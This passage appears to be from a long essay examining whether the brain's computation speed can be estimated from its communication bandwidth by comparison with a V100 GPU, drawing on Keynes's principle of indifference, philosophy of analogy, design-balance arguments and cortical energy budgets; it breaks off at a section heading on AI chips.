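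Keynes tried to repair the principle with two conditions. First, your relevant evidence must be symmetrical, so that for anything relevant you know about one alternative, you know the corresponding thing about the other. Second, you must not be able to split either alternative into smaller ones of the same form, as you can split the British Isles into Great Britain and Ireland. "A is the faster machine" and "B is the faster machine" meet the second condition, because neither splits into smaller claims about which machine is faster. Giving a third of your belief each to "A is far ahead", "they are comparable" and "B is far ahead" would violate it, because these are ranges of ratios, which you can always divide into smaller ranges. Indifference can therefore put your median at parity, but it doesn't determine how probable near-parity is.

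A modern version, in the mathematician Jason Swanson's *The Principles of Probability* (2025), makes the test for symmetry exact. It treats your knowledge as a set of sentences in a formal language. If you can exchange some of the names in those sentences and still have the same knowledge, then any claim must have the same probability as the claim you get by exchanging the names in it. This is step 2 in general form. Swanson thinks the rule is a natural requirement for anyone who treats probability as a measure of evidence, but he leaves it optional because the standard axioms of probability don't rule out favouring A for no reason.

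A more basic objection is that having no preference between two outcomes doesn't justify giving them equal odds. Keynes believed that some probabilities are neither equal nor unequal, because they have no numerical values to compare. He quotes the logician George Boole, who thought that complete ignorance of an event corresponds to the undefined quantity 0/0 rather than to 1/2. On this view, Christiano could be right that it would be strange to have a strong opinion about which computer is better, but you would still have no median guess and could adequately answer "I don't know".

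A philosopher can decline to name a central figure, but a forecaster has to name one. Any figure other than parity would need a reason, and the forecaster has none while the crates are sealed.

### Bertrand's chord

The best-known trouble for the principle comes from geometry. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, drawn at random. As Keynes puts the question, how likely is the chord to be shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside the circle? There are three natural ways to work it out:

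- Fix one end of the chord and let its direction vary evenly. The chord is longer than the side only if it falls within the triangle's 60-degree corner at that point, out of a possible 180 degrees, so the answer is 2/3.
- Fix the direction and let the distance from the centre vary evenly. The chord is shorter when it lies more than half a radius out, so the answer is 1/2.
- Let the chord's midpoint fall evenly over the whole disc. The chord is shorter when the midpoint lies outside an inner circle of half the radius, and that outer region has three quarters of the area, so the answer is 3/4.

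Keynes replied that these are separate problems. A chord has no width, so he treated it as the limit of a very thin area, a triangle in the first method and a four-sided strip in the second. In his view, specifying the shape settles the answer. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) similarly claims that there is a unique solution if you pose the problem unambiguously and apply the principle at the point where the random choice really happens.

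The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to answer Bertrand's question without adding details to it. Bertrand didn't give the circle's size or position, so Jaynes required an answer that didn't depend on either, and concluded that it must be 1/2. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) objects that his method still depends on how you select the chords. Another proposed substitute is the principle of maximum entropy, under which you adopt the least committal distribution that fits what you know. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, argue that it handles the chord problem no better than indifference does.

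Other writers expect less of the principle. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, points out that it is supposed to be sufficient by itself for assigning probabilities rationally. It is not sufficient if someone has to complete the question first. Many statisticians have stopped worrying about this. According to *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010), the debate has lost much of its appeal because they now regard starting distributions as reference tools for handling data rather than expressions of truth.

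The proof for the crates seems safe from Bertrand's paradox, even on a reading that sounds like it would undermine any argument that relies on exchanging names. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as a proof that "labelling invariance" fails, meaning roughly that probabilities based on indifference can change when you relabel the same events. But relabelling a chord by its midpoint instead of its direction stretches some parts of the range and squeezes others, while exchanging A and B only reverses the line of log ratios, without stretching any of it.

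You can't safely derive the correlation from ignorance as well. Keynes gives an example, again from von Kries. You take one card from each of two packs, lay both face down, then turn one over and find that it is black. If each card was equally likely to be black or red, regardless of the other, the second is black with probability 1/2. If you instead began by treating "both black", "both red" and "one of each" as equally likely, the probability is 2/3, so the first card is evidence about the second. Keynes accepts only the first starting point, because "one of each" can arise in two ways and each of the other outcomes in only one. Applied to computers, his choice would mean that ignorance gives you no reason to expect a correlation between dimensions. For a match in communication to narrow your guess about computation, you need facts about how people build computers or how brains evolved.

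### A brain is not a crate

A brain and a V100 GPU are easy to tell apart, so a proof about interchangeable names may not apply to them.

You can apply the principle despite a visible difference if the difference is irrelevant. Keynes notes that when you draw a ball from an urn of black and white balls, you can see that the colours differ, but you judge that colour doesn't affect which ball you draw. If you draw with a magnet, and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, colour does affect which one you get. There is no formula for deciding whether a difference is relevant, so you have to judge that before you apply the principle.

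It also matters whether a difference between the two computers favours one of them. The objection that brains are too unlike chips to compare is a reason to be less certain, but by itself it is no reason to think that either computes more. In the normal model, this doubt raises s2 and lowers ρ without changing m1 or m2. Suppose it raises the spread from 2 to 3 and cuts the correlation from 0.7 to 0.2. After a match in communication, your median is still parity, but the 80 per cent range now extends to a factor of nearly 6,000 either way, and the chance of being within tenfold falls to about 27 per cent. This is the best defence of Christiano's argument against that objection, but it leaves the argument with a very uncertain estimate.

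A more serious asymmetry is that you have read the V100's specifications. In the laptop example, if laptops with a bandwidth of about 50 gigabytes per second usually manage 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s and yours manages 10^12, yours is unusually fast for its bandwidth. Before you looked up your laptop's speed, either laptop was equally likely to be the faster one. Now your colleague's is probably slower, and your median for it should be about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The proof only shows which machine is more likely to be ahead when you know equally little about both. To get a figure in FLOP/s, you also have to assume that the reference machine is typical.

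This explains the conflicting medians at the start of the section. You know that the laptop, the V100 and Sequoia differ enormously in speed, so your beliefs can't be symmetric between the brain and each of them. Assuming that they are repeats the mistake about France and the British Isles. The V100 also may not be typical, since graphics processors do more computation per unit of communication than traditional CPUs did.

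Some of what we know about the brain also favors one side of the comparison. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano allows that biological systems could in theory have large amounts of very efficient computation, which would put the brain ahead of a chip with the same communication. He also sets an upper limit. Cells run on a molecule called ATP, and he is very willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten ATPs to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 10^20 ATPs per second, so Christiano is very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s would be enough to match it. This limit is one-sided evidence, which would spoil the proof under a strict reading of the symmetry condition. But it is a million times the V100's speed, and cutting off such a remote part of the distribution barely moves the median.

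The brain's memory is harder to dismiss. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has about as much memory as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, and he had no rule for weighing this against its weaker communication. Keynes doubted that such a rule always exists. He thought that when one new fact favours a conclusion and another counts against it, you may not be able to say whether the conclusion has become more or less probable.

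The normal model does supply a rule if you are willing to guess the correlations. If the brain has a tenth of the V100's short-distance communication and 10,000 times its memory, the log ratios are −1 and 4. If you expected parity on every dimension, with a spread of 2 on each and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, each log ratio gets a weight of 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. The median for computation is then 0.41 × (4 − 1), or about 1.2. That makes the brain equal to about 17 V100s, or 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, with an 80 per cent range of a factor of 47 either way. Adding memory as a second known dimension has moved the median from below the V100 to well above it.

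But those inputs don't fit together very well. With spreads of 2 and a correlation of 0.7, memory and communication should disagree by five or more orders of magnitude only about once in 800 comparisons. With a correlation of 0.3, they should do so about once in 29. The combination of huge memory and modest communication is therefore some evidence that the dimensions are only weakly correlated when one of the machines is a brain. At a correlation of 0.3, the median falls to about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

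## Is one shared property enough for an argument from analogy?

In the normal model, a match in communication is evidence about computation only if the two are correlated, and not knowing how they are related is no reason to assume that they are. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in arguments from analogy. These usually say that A and B share a property P, A also has a property Q, and so B probably has Q. It is hard to say which shared properties make this conclusion reasonable.

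The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of a pharmacologist named Schaumann, who in 1934 was testing whether compounds similar in structure to morphine relieved spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did.

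The argument about the brain has the same form, where A is the V100, B is the brain, P is a certain level of communication and Q is a speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s. The shared property is much less distinctive than the curved tail, since the V100 and the invented laptop both have it but differ in speed by a factor of a hundred.

### How the similarity argument differs

The similarity argument compares quantities, which can be nearly equal or far apart, while the standard argument from analogy concerns properties that a thing either has or lacks. Their conclusions also differ, because "B probably has Q" means that the chance of Q is better than even, but a median guess of parity doesn't mean that parity is more likely than not. Christiano's median can therefore be reasonable even when the chance that the brain is comparable is well below half.

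Christiano also makes ignorance a premise, since his second step is that you can't measure anything else. Under the textbook guidelines that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects, ignorance counts against an analogy, which gets stronger as you find more similarities and weaker the less you know about the two things. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have inhabitants, because like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill rejected the argument because we knew so little else about the planets.

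Both can be right, because ignorance that favours neither machine weakens the analogy without moving the median.

### Counting likenesses

Mill thought you could measure the strength of an analogy by counting. If A and B agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9. By this rule, two computers that match on the only property you have measured agree in one out of one, so they would be certain to match on everything else. Mill avoided this result by requiring that you know a good deal about both things.

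Knowing more about the brain doesn't fix the rule, because the score depends on how we count properties. If we count a factor of ten as agreement, the brain and the V100 agree on short-distance communication but not on long-distance communication, memory or power, which is one out of four. If we treat communication as a single property, the score is one out of three or zero out of three, depending on which distance we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this dependence on counting as a general objection to Mill, and adds that whoever presents an analogy tends to pick the similarities that suit it. The second objection seems mostly not to apply to Christiano, since in Open Philanthropy's notes he chooses communication because it is easy to estimate.

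Philosophers still use Keynes's terms for sorting what we know about two things, A and B. The positive analogy is everything you know they share, the negative analogy is every way you know they differ, and the neutral analogy is what you know about A but not about B. The brain's computation belongs to the neutral analogy, while memory and power, which Carlsmith added to Christiano's comparison, belong to the negative analogy.

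In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes also tried to explain why one similarity should be evidence of another. He supposed that an object's many properties arise from a smaller, finite number of underlying ones, which he called generators. Properties with the same generators occur together, so finding some of them gives you a chance of finding the rest. A varied set of shared properties takes many generators to produce, so those generators are relatively likely to produce the inferred property too. A single shared property gives much less reason to expect the inferred one.

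He also warns that different things can produce the same property in different objects. The V100's bandwidth comes from memory chips wired to a processor, and the brain's comes from billions of axons. Even if everything that gives a chip high bandwidth also gives it fast arithmetic, axons might not give a brain fast arithmetic.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes could show that a positive analogy raises the probability of the conclusion when there is no negative analogy. But the philosopher of science Mary Hesse pointed out that the probability in his scheme doesn't change at all if there is any significant known difference. The brain's much larger memory would then be enough to keep the match in communication from supporting the conclusion. This seems too strict, because it would also rule out most successful analogies, including the one between meperidine and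 morphine if the two drugs differ in any significant way.

### The link between communication and computation

Hesse's own account, published in 1966, relies less on counting and more on how P and Q are related within A. She set three conditions:

1. The likenesses must include observable properties.
2. P and Q must be causally related in A, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in B.
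3. A and B must not be known to differ in anything essential, which roughly means anything with a close causal connection to the properties they share.

The third condition explains why physicists had to give up treating heat as a fluid. The comparison had helped them develop the theory of heat conduction, but conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, and heat turned out not to be conserved.

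The brain and the V100 roughly meet the first condition, although the brain's bandwidth is calculated from firing rates, not measured directly. The second condition requires a cause that connects bandwidth with computing speed. In both brains and chips, that cause might be the need to divide limited energy and space between them. But Hesse wanted the relation to hold "in a favorable sense", and when energy and space are fixed, more bandwidth could mean less computing speed. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Memory is closely tied to memory bandwidth, so a difference of several thousandfold in memory looks essential. On Hesse's account, the analogy is acceptable only if someone can establish the causal link and show that the difference in memory doesn't matter.

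She may have asked for too much. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted the fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to pointed rods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a good argument because the correlation was strong. But Franklin had twelve shared properties, while Christiano has only one. Franklin could also test his prediction with a metal rod, whereas no comparable instrument can measure the brain's FLOP/s.

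The philosopher Paul Bartha accepts correlations between P and Q as well as causal connections. He asks you first to state the connection between P and Q in A, and then to check that no critical difference would prevent the same connection from holding in B. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. You might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To test this guess, Bartha would have you list the assumptions used in the proof for rectangles and check whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions.

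Christiano's version of the similarity argument fails the first test because it includes no connection between communication and computation. The V100 alone can't be used to find one either, because it has only one bandwidth and one speed, and finding a correlation requires many machines. Carlsmith's version does include a connection, that an engineer's skill affects both.

The second test is whether the brain has whatever that connection depends on. Natural selection might take the place of skill, but other influences on a chip's balance have no obvious counterpart in the brain. For example, Christiano thought ease of programming influenced that balance, but nobody writes programs for a brain.

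Passing both tests would still not justify a median guess. Bartha claims only that a conclusion which passes is plausible enough to investigate, and speeds of 10^13, 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s could all meet that standard.

### A fact instead of a rule

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that no list of conditions will separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the two systems, which you have to establish by investigation.

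One of his examples is very close to Christiano's problem, because it uses a quantity that is easy to measure to predict one that is hard to measure. When hot gas flows through a cooler tube, it loses momentum through friction with the wall, and it also loses heat to the wall. Engineers can find the friction from the drop in pressure along the tube, but the rate of heat loss is much harder to measure. If the flow is turbulent, the same eddies carry both momentum and heat to the wall, so you might expect the two losses to be proportional. The Reynolds analogy states this as an equation:

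f/8 = St

Here f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Engineers tested the equation by experiment. It is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

So one shared quantity can be enough if we have an equation that connects it to the other quantity and know where that equation holds. For computers, the simplest candidate is the fixed-ratio estimate, C = k × B, where k is the number of operations per byte moved. If we knew brains had the same k as chips, we could calculate C from B without the similarity argument.

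Norton makes a similar point about Galileo, who saw bright points on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and concluded that they were mountaintops. Galileo compared them to mountains on Earth at sunrise, but his inference depended on the moon's moving dark patches being shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. The Earth was just a convenient example. On Norton's view, the V100 could be at most a convenient example too, and the estimate for the brain would depend on a fact about k that nobody has established.

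He also describes an analogy that worked for one quantity but not another. Physicists in the 1930s modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The model gave a good estimate of when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split, but a poor estimate of its energy levels. Similarly, even if communication turned out to be a good guide to the brain's computation, it could be a bad guide to its memory.

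The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the underlying fact is often unclear, and that when it is, Norton's theory gives us no useful way to judge the analogy. This is true of the brain. A forecaster who needs an estimate now can't wait for someone to measure k, and may have to use the similarity argument with a wide spread. But Norton is probably right that measurements would improve the estimate more than a better theory of analogy would.

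### Which measure should count?

All these accounts assume that you have already picked out the relevant likeness. The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked that assumption in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He argues that any two things share some property, and that if you count every grouping as a property, any two things share exactly as many properties as any other two. Suppose the world contained only a brain, a V100 and a teapot. Any two of them would belong together in exactly two groups, the pair and the full set, so by this count the brain is as similar to the teapot as to the V100.

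Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, discusses a related result that the physicist Satosi Watanabe called the theorem of the ugly duckling. One way to avoid its absurd conclusion, that everything is equally similar to everything else, is to accept only a limited set of genuine properties. But Quine (1969) complained that defining similarity by shared properties leaves you with the unpromising task of deciding what to count as a property.

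Measurements have the same problem, because you can invent one on which two machines match. The brain has about a tenth of the V100's short-distance communication bandwidth and about 10,000 times its memory. On these figures, the fourth power of bandwidth multiplied by memory is equal for the two, since (1/10)^4 × 10,000 = 1. You can construct a similar formula for any two machines that differ on two dimensions.

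The match can also be on an ordinary measure, such as mass. Suppose two laptops each weigh 1.4 kilograms, but one is new and the other is 25 years old. The new one is probably hundreds of times faster, but you couldn't learn that by weighing them. A human brain also weighs about 1.4 kilograms. If a match in mass were enough, the similarity argument would give a median for the brain hundreds of times higher when you used the new laptop than when you used the old one.

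The best reply is that the measure must capture part of what the system is built or selected to do. Carlsmith's requirement that the dimension be "important to performance" is a version of this. Engineers pay for bandwidth because it makes a computer work better. A computer's bandwidth therefore partly reflects the money and skill that went into the whole machine, which could also have raised its speed. Mass is mostly a drawback, and laptop designers try to keep it down whatever the machine's speed. No one designs a computer to maximise the fourth power of its bandwidth times its memory.

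Evolution selects for behaviour that depends on communication within the brain, not for bytes per second itself. Axons take up a lot of the brain's energy and space, which suggests that they contribute enough to justify it.

This reply is compatible with much of what Goodman says. He accepts that similarity is clear enough when the context settles what matters. At an airport, the pilot cares how much the bags weigh, and the passenger cares who owns them and where they are going. If you were loading the two laptops onto a plane, mass would be the right property to compare.

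The reply doesn't perfectly separate informative measures from uninformative ones. Mass can be informative over a wide enough range, since a supercomputer weighs far more than a laptop largely because it contains many more processors. Equal bandwidth can be misleading when two machines do different work. A computer built to search large databases might need as much bandwidth as a V100 but only a fraction of its arithmetic capacity.

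Requiring only one shared property also leaves too many measures to choose from. Computers are built to store data, to move it over short and long distances, and to follow links through it, and brains plausibly evolved to do all of these. Even with the V100 as the only reference machine, the estimate of the brain's computation based on memory was thousands of times higher than the one based on communication. To prefer the communication estimate, you need a reason to think that computation is more closely tied to communication than to memory.

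## Why might communication and computation be balanced in a machine?

Computation may be tied to communication because the two compete for the same resources. A chip can't spend the same joule on moving data and on arithmetic, and wires take up space that could hold more processing circuits. Brains face a similar trade-off. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano suggests estimating the brain's computation from its communication, using what we know about how engineers balance the two. Unlike his appeal to ignorance, this argument offers a possible cause for the similarity.

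The brain has tight limits on both energy and space. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, report that the brain uses 20 per cent of an adult's resting energy, and that the energy supply limits neurons in the human cortex to an average of less than one spike per second. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they also push neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel. Axons and dendrites fill about 60 per cent of the grey matter (the tissue that holds most of the cortex's cell bodies and synapses), and an analysis they cite found that this fraction minimises local delays. Evolution therefore seems able to find good compromises, although this one is between signal speed and neuron density rather than between communication and computation.

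### The case for an even split

How a designer should divide a budget between communication and computation depends on the production function, a formula for the machine's overall performance given the amount of each input. Christiano would start with something like logarithmic returns, where each doubling of an input adds the same amount of value. He thinks a 50/50 split is reasonable for a wide range of production functions when the two inputs are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful.

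He gives two reasons to expect a balance. First, spending half the budget on either input will probably get you at least half of the most it can provide. Second, moving away from an even split reduces spending on one input by a larger proportion than it increases spending on the other. Cutting communication from 50 to 25 per cent of the budget halves the spending on it, but raises spending on computation by only half, from 50 to 75 per cent.

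We can prove a version of this if we assume that returns to scale are constant (doubling both communication and computation doubles the output), prices are fixed, and more of either input never makes a machine worse.

1. Take the best design your budget allows, however it divides the money.
2. Halve its spending on both inputs. Its output also halves.
3. This smaller design spends at most half of your original budget on communication, and at most half on computation.
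4. An even split of the original budget spends exactly half on each. It therefore buys at least as much of both as the smaller design does, and produces at least half of the best attainable output.

An even split of the budget between two inputs does worst when one input is useless, because half the money is wasted. If performance is instead X^0.8·Y^0.2, where X and Y are the two inputs' shares of the budget, the best split is 80/20, which gives 0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2, or about 0.61. An even split gives 0.5, about 82 per cent of the best.

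An even split is therefore a good choice for a designer who doesn't know the production function, but this isn't evidence that designers actually choose it. In the same example, any share for X between 50 and about 96 per cent gives at least 82 per cent of the best output. A chip company or natural selection could end up almost anywhere in that range with little loss of output. If two machines each spend between 20 and 80 per cent of their budgets on communication, their ratios of computation spending to communication spending can differ by up to a factor of 16.

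Engineers may also be designing for a high benchmark ranking rather than overall performance. AI Impacts quotes John Gustafson, a director at Intel Labs, who complained that vendors had made double-precision arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly helped predict performance across the full range of applications. The TOP500 ranking rewards fast double-precision arithmetic, so a company that wants a high place has a reason to overspend on it.

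No one ranks brains this way, and AI Impacts takes their heavy use of energy for communication as a sign that extra communication is valuable to them. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that communication is more valuable to the brain than computation. In a well-balanced system, the last joule used for each brings the same benefit, even if one uses far more energy in total.

### Equal spending and equal quantities

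The similarity argument compares bytes and operations per second. Even if the brain and a chip both split their energy evenly between communication and computation, you can't calculate those rates from their energy use without knowing how much energy each byte and each operation takes.

Let E be a system's power in watts and q the share it spends on communication. Let p_B be the energy needed to move a byte and p_C the energy needed for an operation. Then:

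- Communication: B = qE/p_B
- Computation: C = (1 − q)E/p_C

Dividing the second by the first gives

C/B = ((1 − q)/q) × (p_B/p_C)

With an even split, (1 − q)/q is 1, so C/B equals p_B/p_C, the relative price of communication. This is the number of operations that cost as much as moving one byte. Two systems with even splits and the same communication have the same computation only if this relative price is the same in both.

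For example, suppose that moving a byte takes as much energy as 100 operations in a chip and 10,000 in a brain. Suppose also that both split their energy evenly between communication and computation, and that both move 10^12 bytes per second. The chip then performs 10^14 operations per second and the brain performs 10^16. By the similarity argument, the brain would also perform 10^14, which is too low by a factor of 100 because moving a byte, relative to an operation, takes 100 times as much energy in the brain as in the chip.

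The argument works if both systems have the same split, even an uneven one. If both spent 80 per cent on communication, (1 − q)/q would be the same for both and would cancel in the comparison. Total power cancels too, which helps in comparing the brain, at 20 watts, with the V100, at 300. If the brain were 15 times more efficient at both moving and processing data, its lower power wouldn't affect the comparison.

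In the equation, k, the number of operations per byte in the fixed-ratio estimate, depends on how a system divides its energy between computation and communication, and on how much energy it takes to move a byte relative to performing an operation.

According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, an electronic computer uses about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^−14 joules) to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, which is roughly 64,000 times more. The two numbers take up eight bytes, so moving one byte uses as much energy as about 8,000 additions. The ratio would be smaller for multiplications, which use more energy than additions, or for data stored close to the processor.

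To compare the resources a brain needs for a unit of communication and for an operation, you first have to decide what counts as an operation. That difficulty made communication the easier starting point.

The resources needed for communication also depend on size. AI Impacts points out that as a computer gets bigger, the number of connections its processors need to communicate quickly grows faster than the number of processors. Something similar seems to happen in brains. White matter consists largely of long axons that connect distant areas, and Laughlin and Sejnowski show that across 59 mammal species, its volume rises as roughly the 1.23 power of grey matter volume. A species with a thousand times more grey matter would have about five times as much white matter per unit of grey matter. So even among brains, the share of space taken up by long-distance wiring does not seem to be fixed.

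### If the brain computes cheaply

If brains have the very efficient computation that Christiano allows for, operations would take far fewer resources relative to moving data in a brain than in a chip. A brain that split its resources evenly between computation and communication would then compute much more than a chip with the same communication.

His reply is that a machine with less computation might still match the brain's overall performance by communicating more, which would make each of its operations more useful. How much more communication it needs depends on the production function. Suppose the brain performs 100 times as many operations as the machine:

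| Performance formula | Extra communication the machine needs |
|---|---|
| C^0.2 × B^0.8 | About 3 times |
| C^0.5 × B^0.5 | 100 times |
| C^0.8 × B^0.2 | 10^8 times |

With equal exponents, the V100's tenfold lead in short-distance communication would make up for a tenfold deficit in computation, so the chip could match a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. The reply is much weaker if computation matters more, and it fails if a task needs a fixed number of operations within a given time, because faster delivery of data can't help a processor that is already running at full speed.

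Anyone who makes this reply also gives up the claim that the two systems have similar computation. That matters less for Carlsmith's question of how many FLOP/s would be enough, since a machine that compensates with communication could need fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses.

### How engineers describe balance

Engineers have long had rules of thumb for balance, but these usually concern quantities rather than shares of a budget. Two of the best known come from Gene Amdahl, who helped design IBM's mainframes in the 1960s. Under his rules, a balanced computer has one byte of memory and one bit per second of input and output for every instruction it executes per second. A computer that executes a million instructions per second should have a megabyte of memory and 125 kilobytes per second of input and output.

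If we treat each floating-point operation as an instruction, the V100 has about 1/3,000 of the memory and 1/40 of the input and output that the rules call for at its speed. This exaggerates the shortfall, because one instruction on a graphics processor can perform many operations. But if the memory rule can be so far off for a chip, there is little reason to trust it for a brain, even though its answer there is attractive. By that rule, the brain's estimated 10^14 to 10^15 bytes would suit 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, and Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough.

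The roofline model, which the computer scientists Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, makes balance depend on the program. It uses a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A V100 has a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 10^12 bytes per second. When it runs one layer of a neural network on an input, it multiplies each of the layer's many stored weights by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the intensity is one operation per byte if we ignore the much smaller traffic in inputs and results. The chip can then reach only 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1 per cent of its peak. If it processes 100 inputs together,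 it can fetch each weight once and use it 100 times, which raises the intensity to 100 and lets the chip reach its peak. Larger batches don't increase the speed further, because arithmetic is now the limit.

Memory bandwidth would limit a simple brain simulation on V100 GPUs more than arithmetic would. Suppose the simulation fetches one byte and performs one operation whenever a spike reaches a synapse. AI Impacts estimates that this happens 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 times per second in a human brain. Seven V100s could perform the operations at even the highest rate, but fetching the bytes would require the memory bandwidth of 18 to 640 V100s.

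In the roofline model, a program with an intensity of 100 leaves some bandwidth unused on a machine with fewer than 100 operations per second for each byte per second, and some arithmetic unused on a machine with more. The best machine for the program therefore has a ratio of 100, whatever the prices are. If two machines are well designed for the same program and have equal communication, they should also have equal computation, even if their builders paid very different relative prices.

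But this requires the brain and the V100 to do work of similar intensity. It isn't clear what intensity would mean for the brain, because the V100 fetches data from separate memory chips, while the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place.

The roofline model's support for balance also doesn't combine well with the even split. If moving a byte takes as much energy as 8,000 additions, a machine built for 100 operations per byte would use about 99 per cent of its energy on communication. If computation then took less energy, the best design would keep the same ratio of operations to bytes, and computation's share of the energy would shrink further. Under logarithmic returns, by contrast, the best design would keep the shares fixed and perform more operations.

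Christiano says that current supercomputers spend fairly comparable amounts of energy on computation and on communication, including communication within chips. That supports a roughly even split for large machines, but the comparison also requires the brain to divide its energy similarly.

### How the cortex divides its energy

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, calculated that communication and computation are not balanced in the cortex. A neuron combines the signals it receives through its synapses and fires once enough have arrived. Levy and Calvert treat this combining as the computation, and write a formula for how much information it yields per joule. They count the spikes that travel along axons and the release of transmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses, as communication.

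Levy and Calvert then worked out how much energy goes to computation and how much to communication. The usual figure of 20 watts for the brain counts the energy in the glucose available to it, but cells must first convert glucose into ATP, and the cortex is only part of the brain. Of the energy available as ATP, they estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. This is the 35 to 1 ratio in their title, so communication takes about 97 per cent of the energy spent on the two.

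The figures have changed over time. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), a preprint from the previous year, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at more than 20 times as much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites the 2021 paper for a communication share of about 95 per cent, but that is a ratio of 19 to 1, which is closer to the preprint's figure.

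Redefining computation matters far more than these revisions. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) also counted the energy a neuron uses for internal communication as communication, which left even less to count as computation. They concluded that communication accounts for 99.998 per cent of the energy, about 50,000 times as much as computation.

Some ways of counting also give a nearly even split. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) estimates that in rodents, 47 per cent of the energy goes to spikes, 34 per cent to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving neurons, 13 per cent to keeping neurons at their resting voltage and 3 per cent to recycling glutamate. If we count spikes and recycling as communication and the effects on receiving neurons as computation, the ratio is 50 to 34, or about 60/40. Adding the resting voltage to computation makes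 it 50 to 47. These groupings aren't the paper's own. Grey matter also excludes most of the long axons, so a whole-brain budget would probably lean further towards communication.

Levy and Calvert have some evidence for their definition, because it leads to two predictions of how many synaptic signals it takes to fire a neuron, 2,500 and 2,000, that agree fairly well. But they chose the definition by assuming that evolution tends to produce energy-efficient results, and then divided the energy between communication and computation to fit it. A different view of what neurons compute could put many of the same costs in the other category.

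If 35 to 1 is right, the proof about even splits still holds, but it doesn't describe the brain. Suppose performance follows the same kind of formula as X^0.8·Y^0.2, with exponents that make 35 to 1 the best division. An even split would then give about 57 per cent of the best output, so natural selection would have tended to work against it. If an even split were best, a brain that divided its energy 35 to 1 would reach only about a third of its possible performance. That would be surprising in an organ that uses a fifth of the body's resting energy.

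How much the brain's uneven energy split changes the estimate of its computation depends on the ratio of energy per FLOP to energy per unit of communication. Suppose a chip splits its energy evenly between computation and communication, communicates as much as the brain and performs 10^14 FLOP/s. If this ratio is the same in both, the brain performs 35 times less computation than the chip, or about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. For the brain to match the chip, its ratio would have to be 35 times lower.

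The brain may use little of its energy on computation because each operation takes little energy. If neurons need a fixed number of operations for each signal they receive, as in the roofline model, low-energy operations would take up only a small share of the brain's energy, and the brain could still compute as much as the chip or more. If returns to computation are logarithmic, the small share would mean that extra computation does little for the brain's performance, and it would not indicate how much energy each operation takes.

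How close the brain's computation comes to the physical minimum energy also depends on how computation is defined, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the brain computes with little energy. Levy and Calvert found that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the least energy that physics allows for the same number of bits. Using the narrower definition, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish predicted that one aspect of a neuron's computation comes close to that minimum.

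## How closely do the measures move together in real computers?

Computer makers publish both how fast their machines calculate and how fast they move data, so the problem of defining these measures for the brain doesn't arise here. We can therefore test the similarity argument directly by comparing the computation speeds of machines that match in communication. We can also use these figures to estimate b, the fraction of a lead in communication that we should expect to carry over to computation.

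### Nine AI chips

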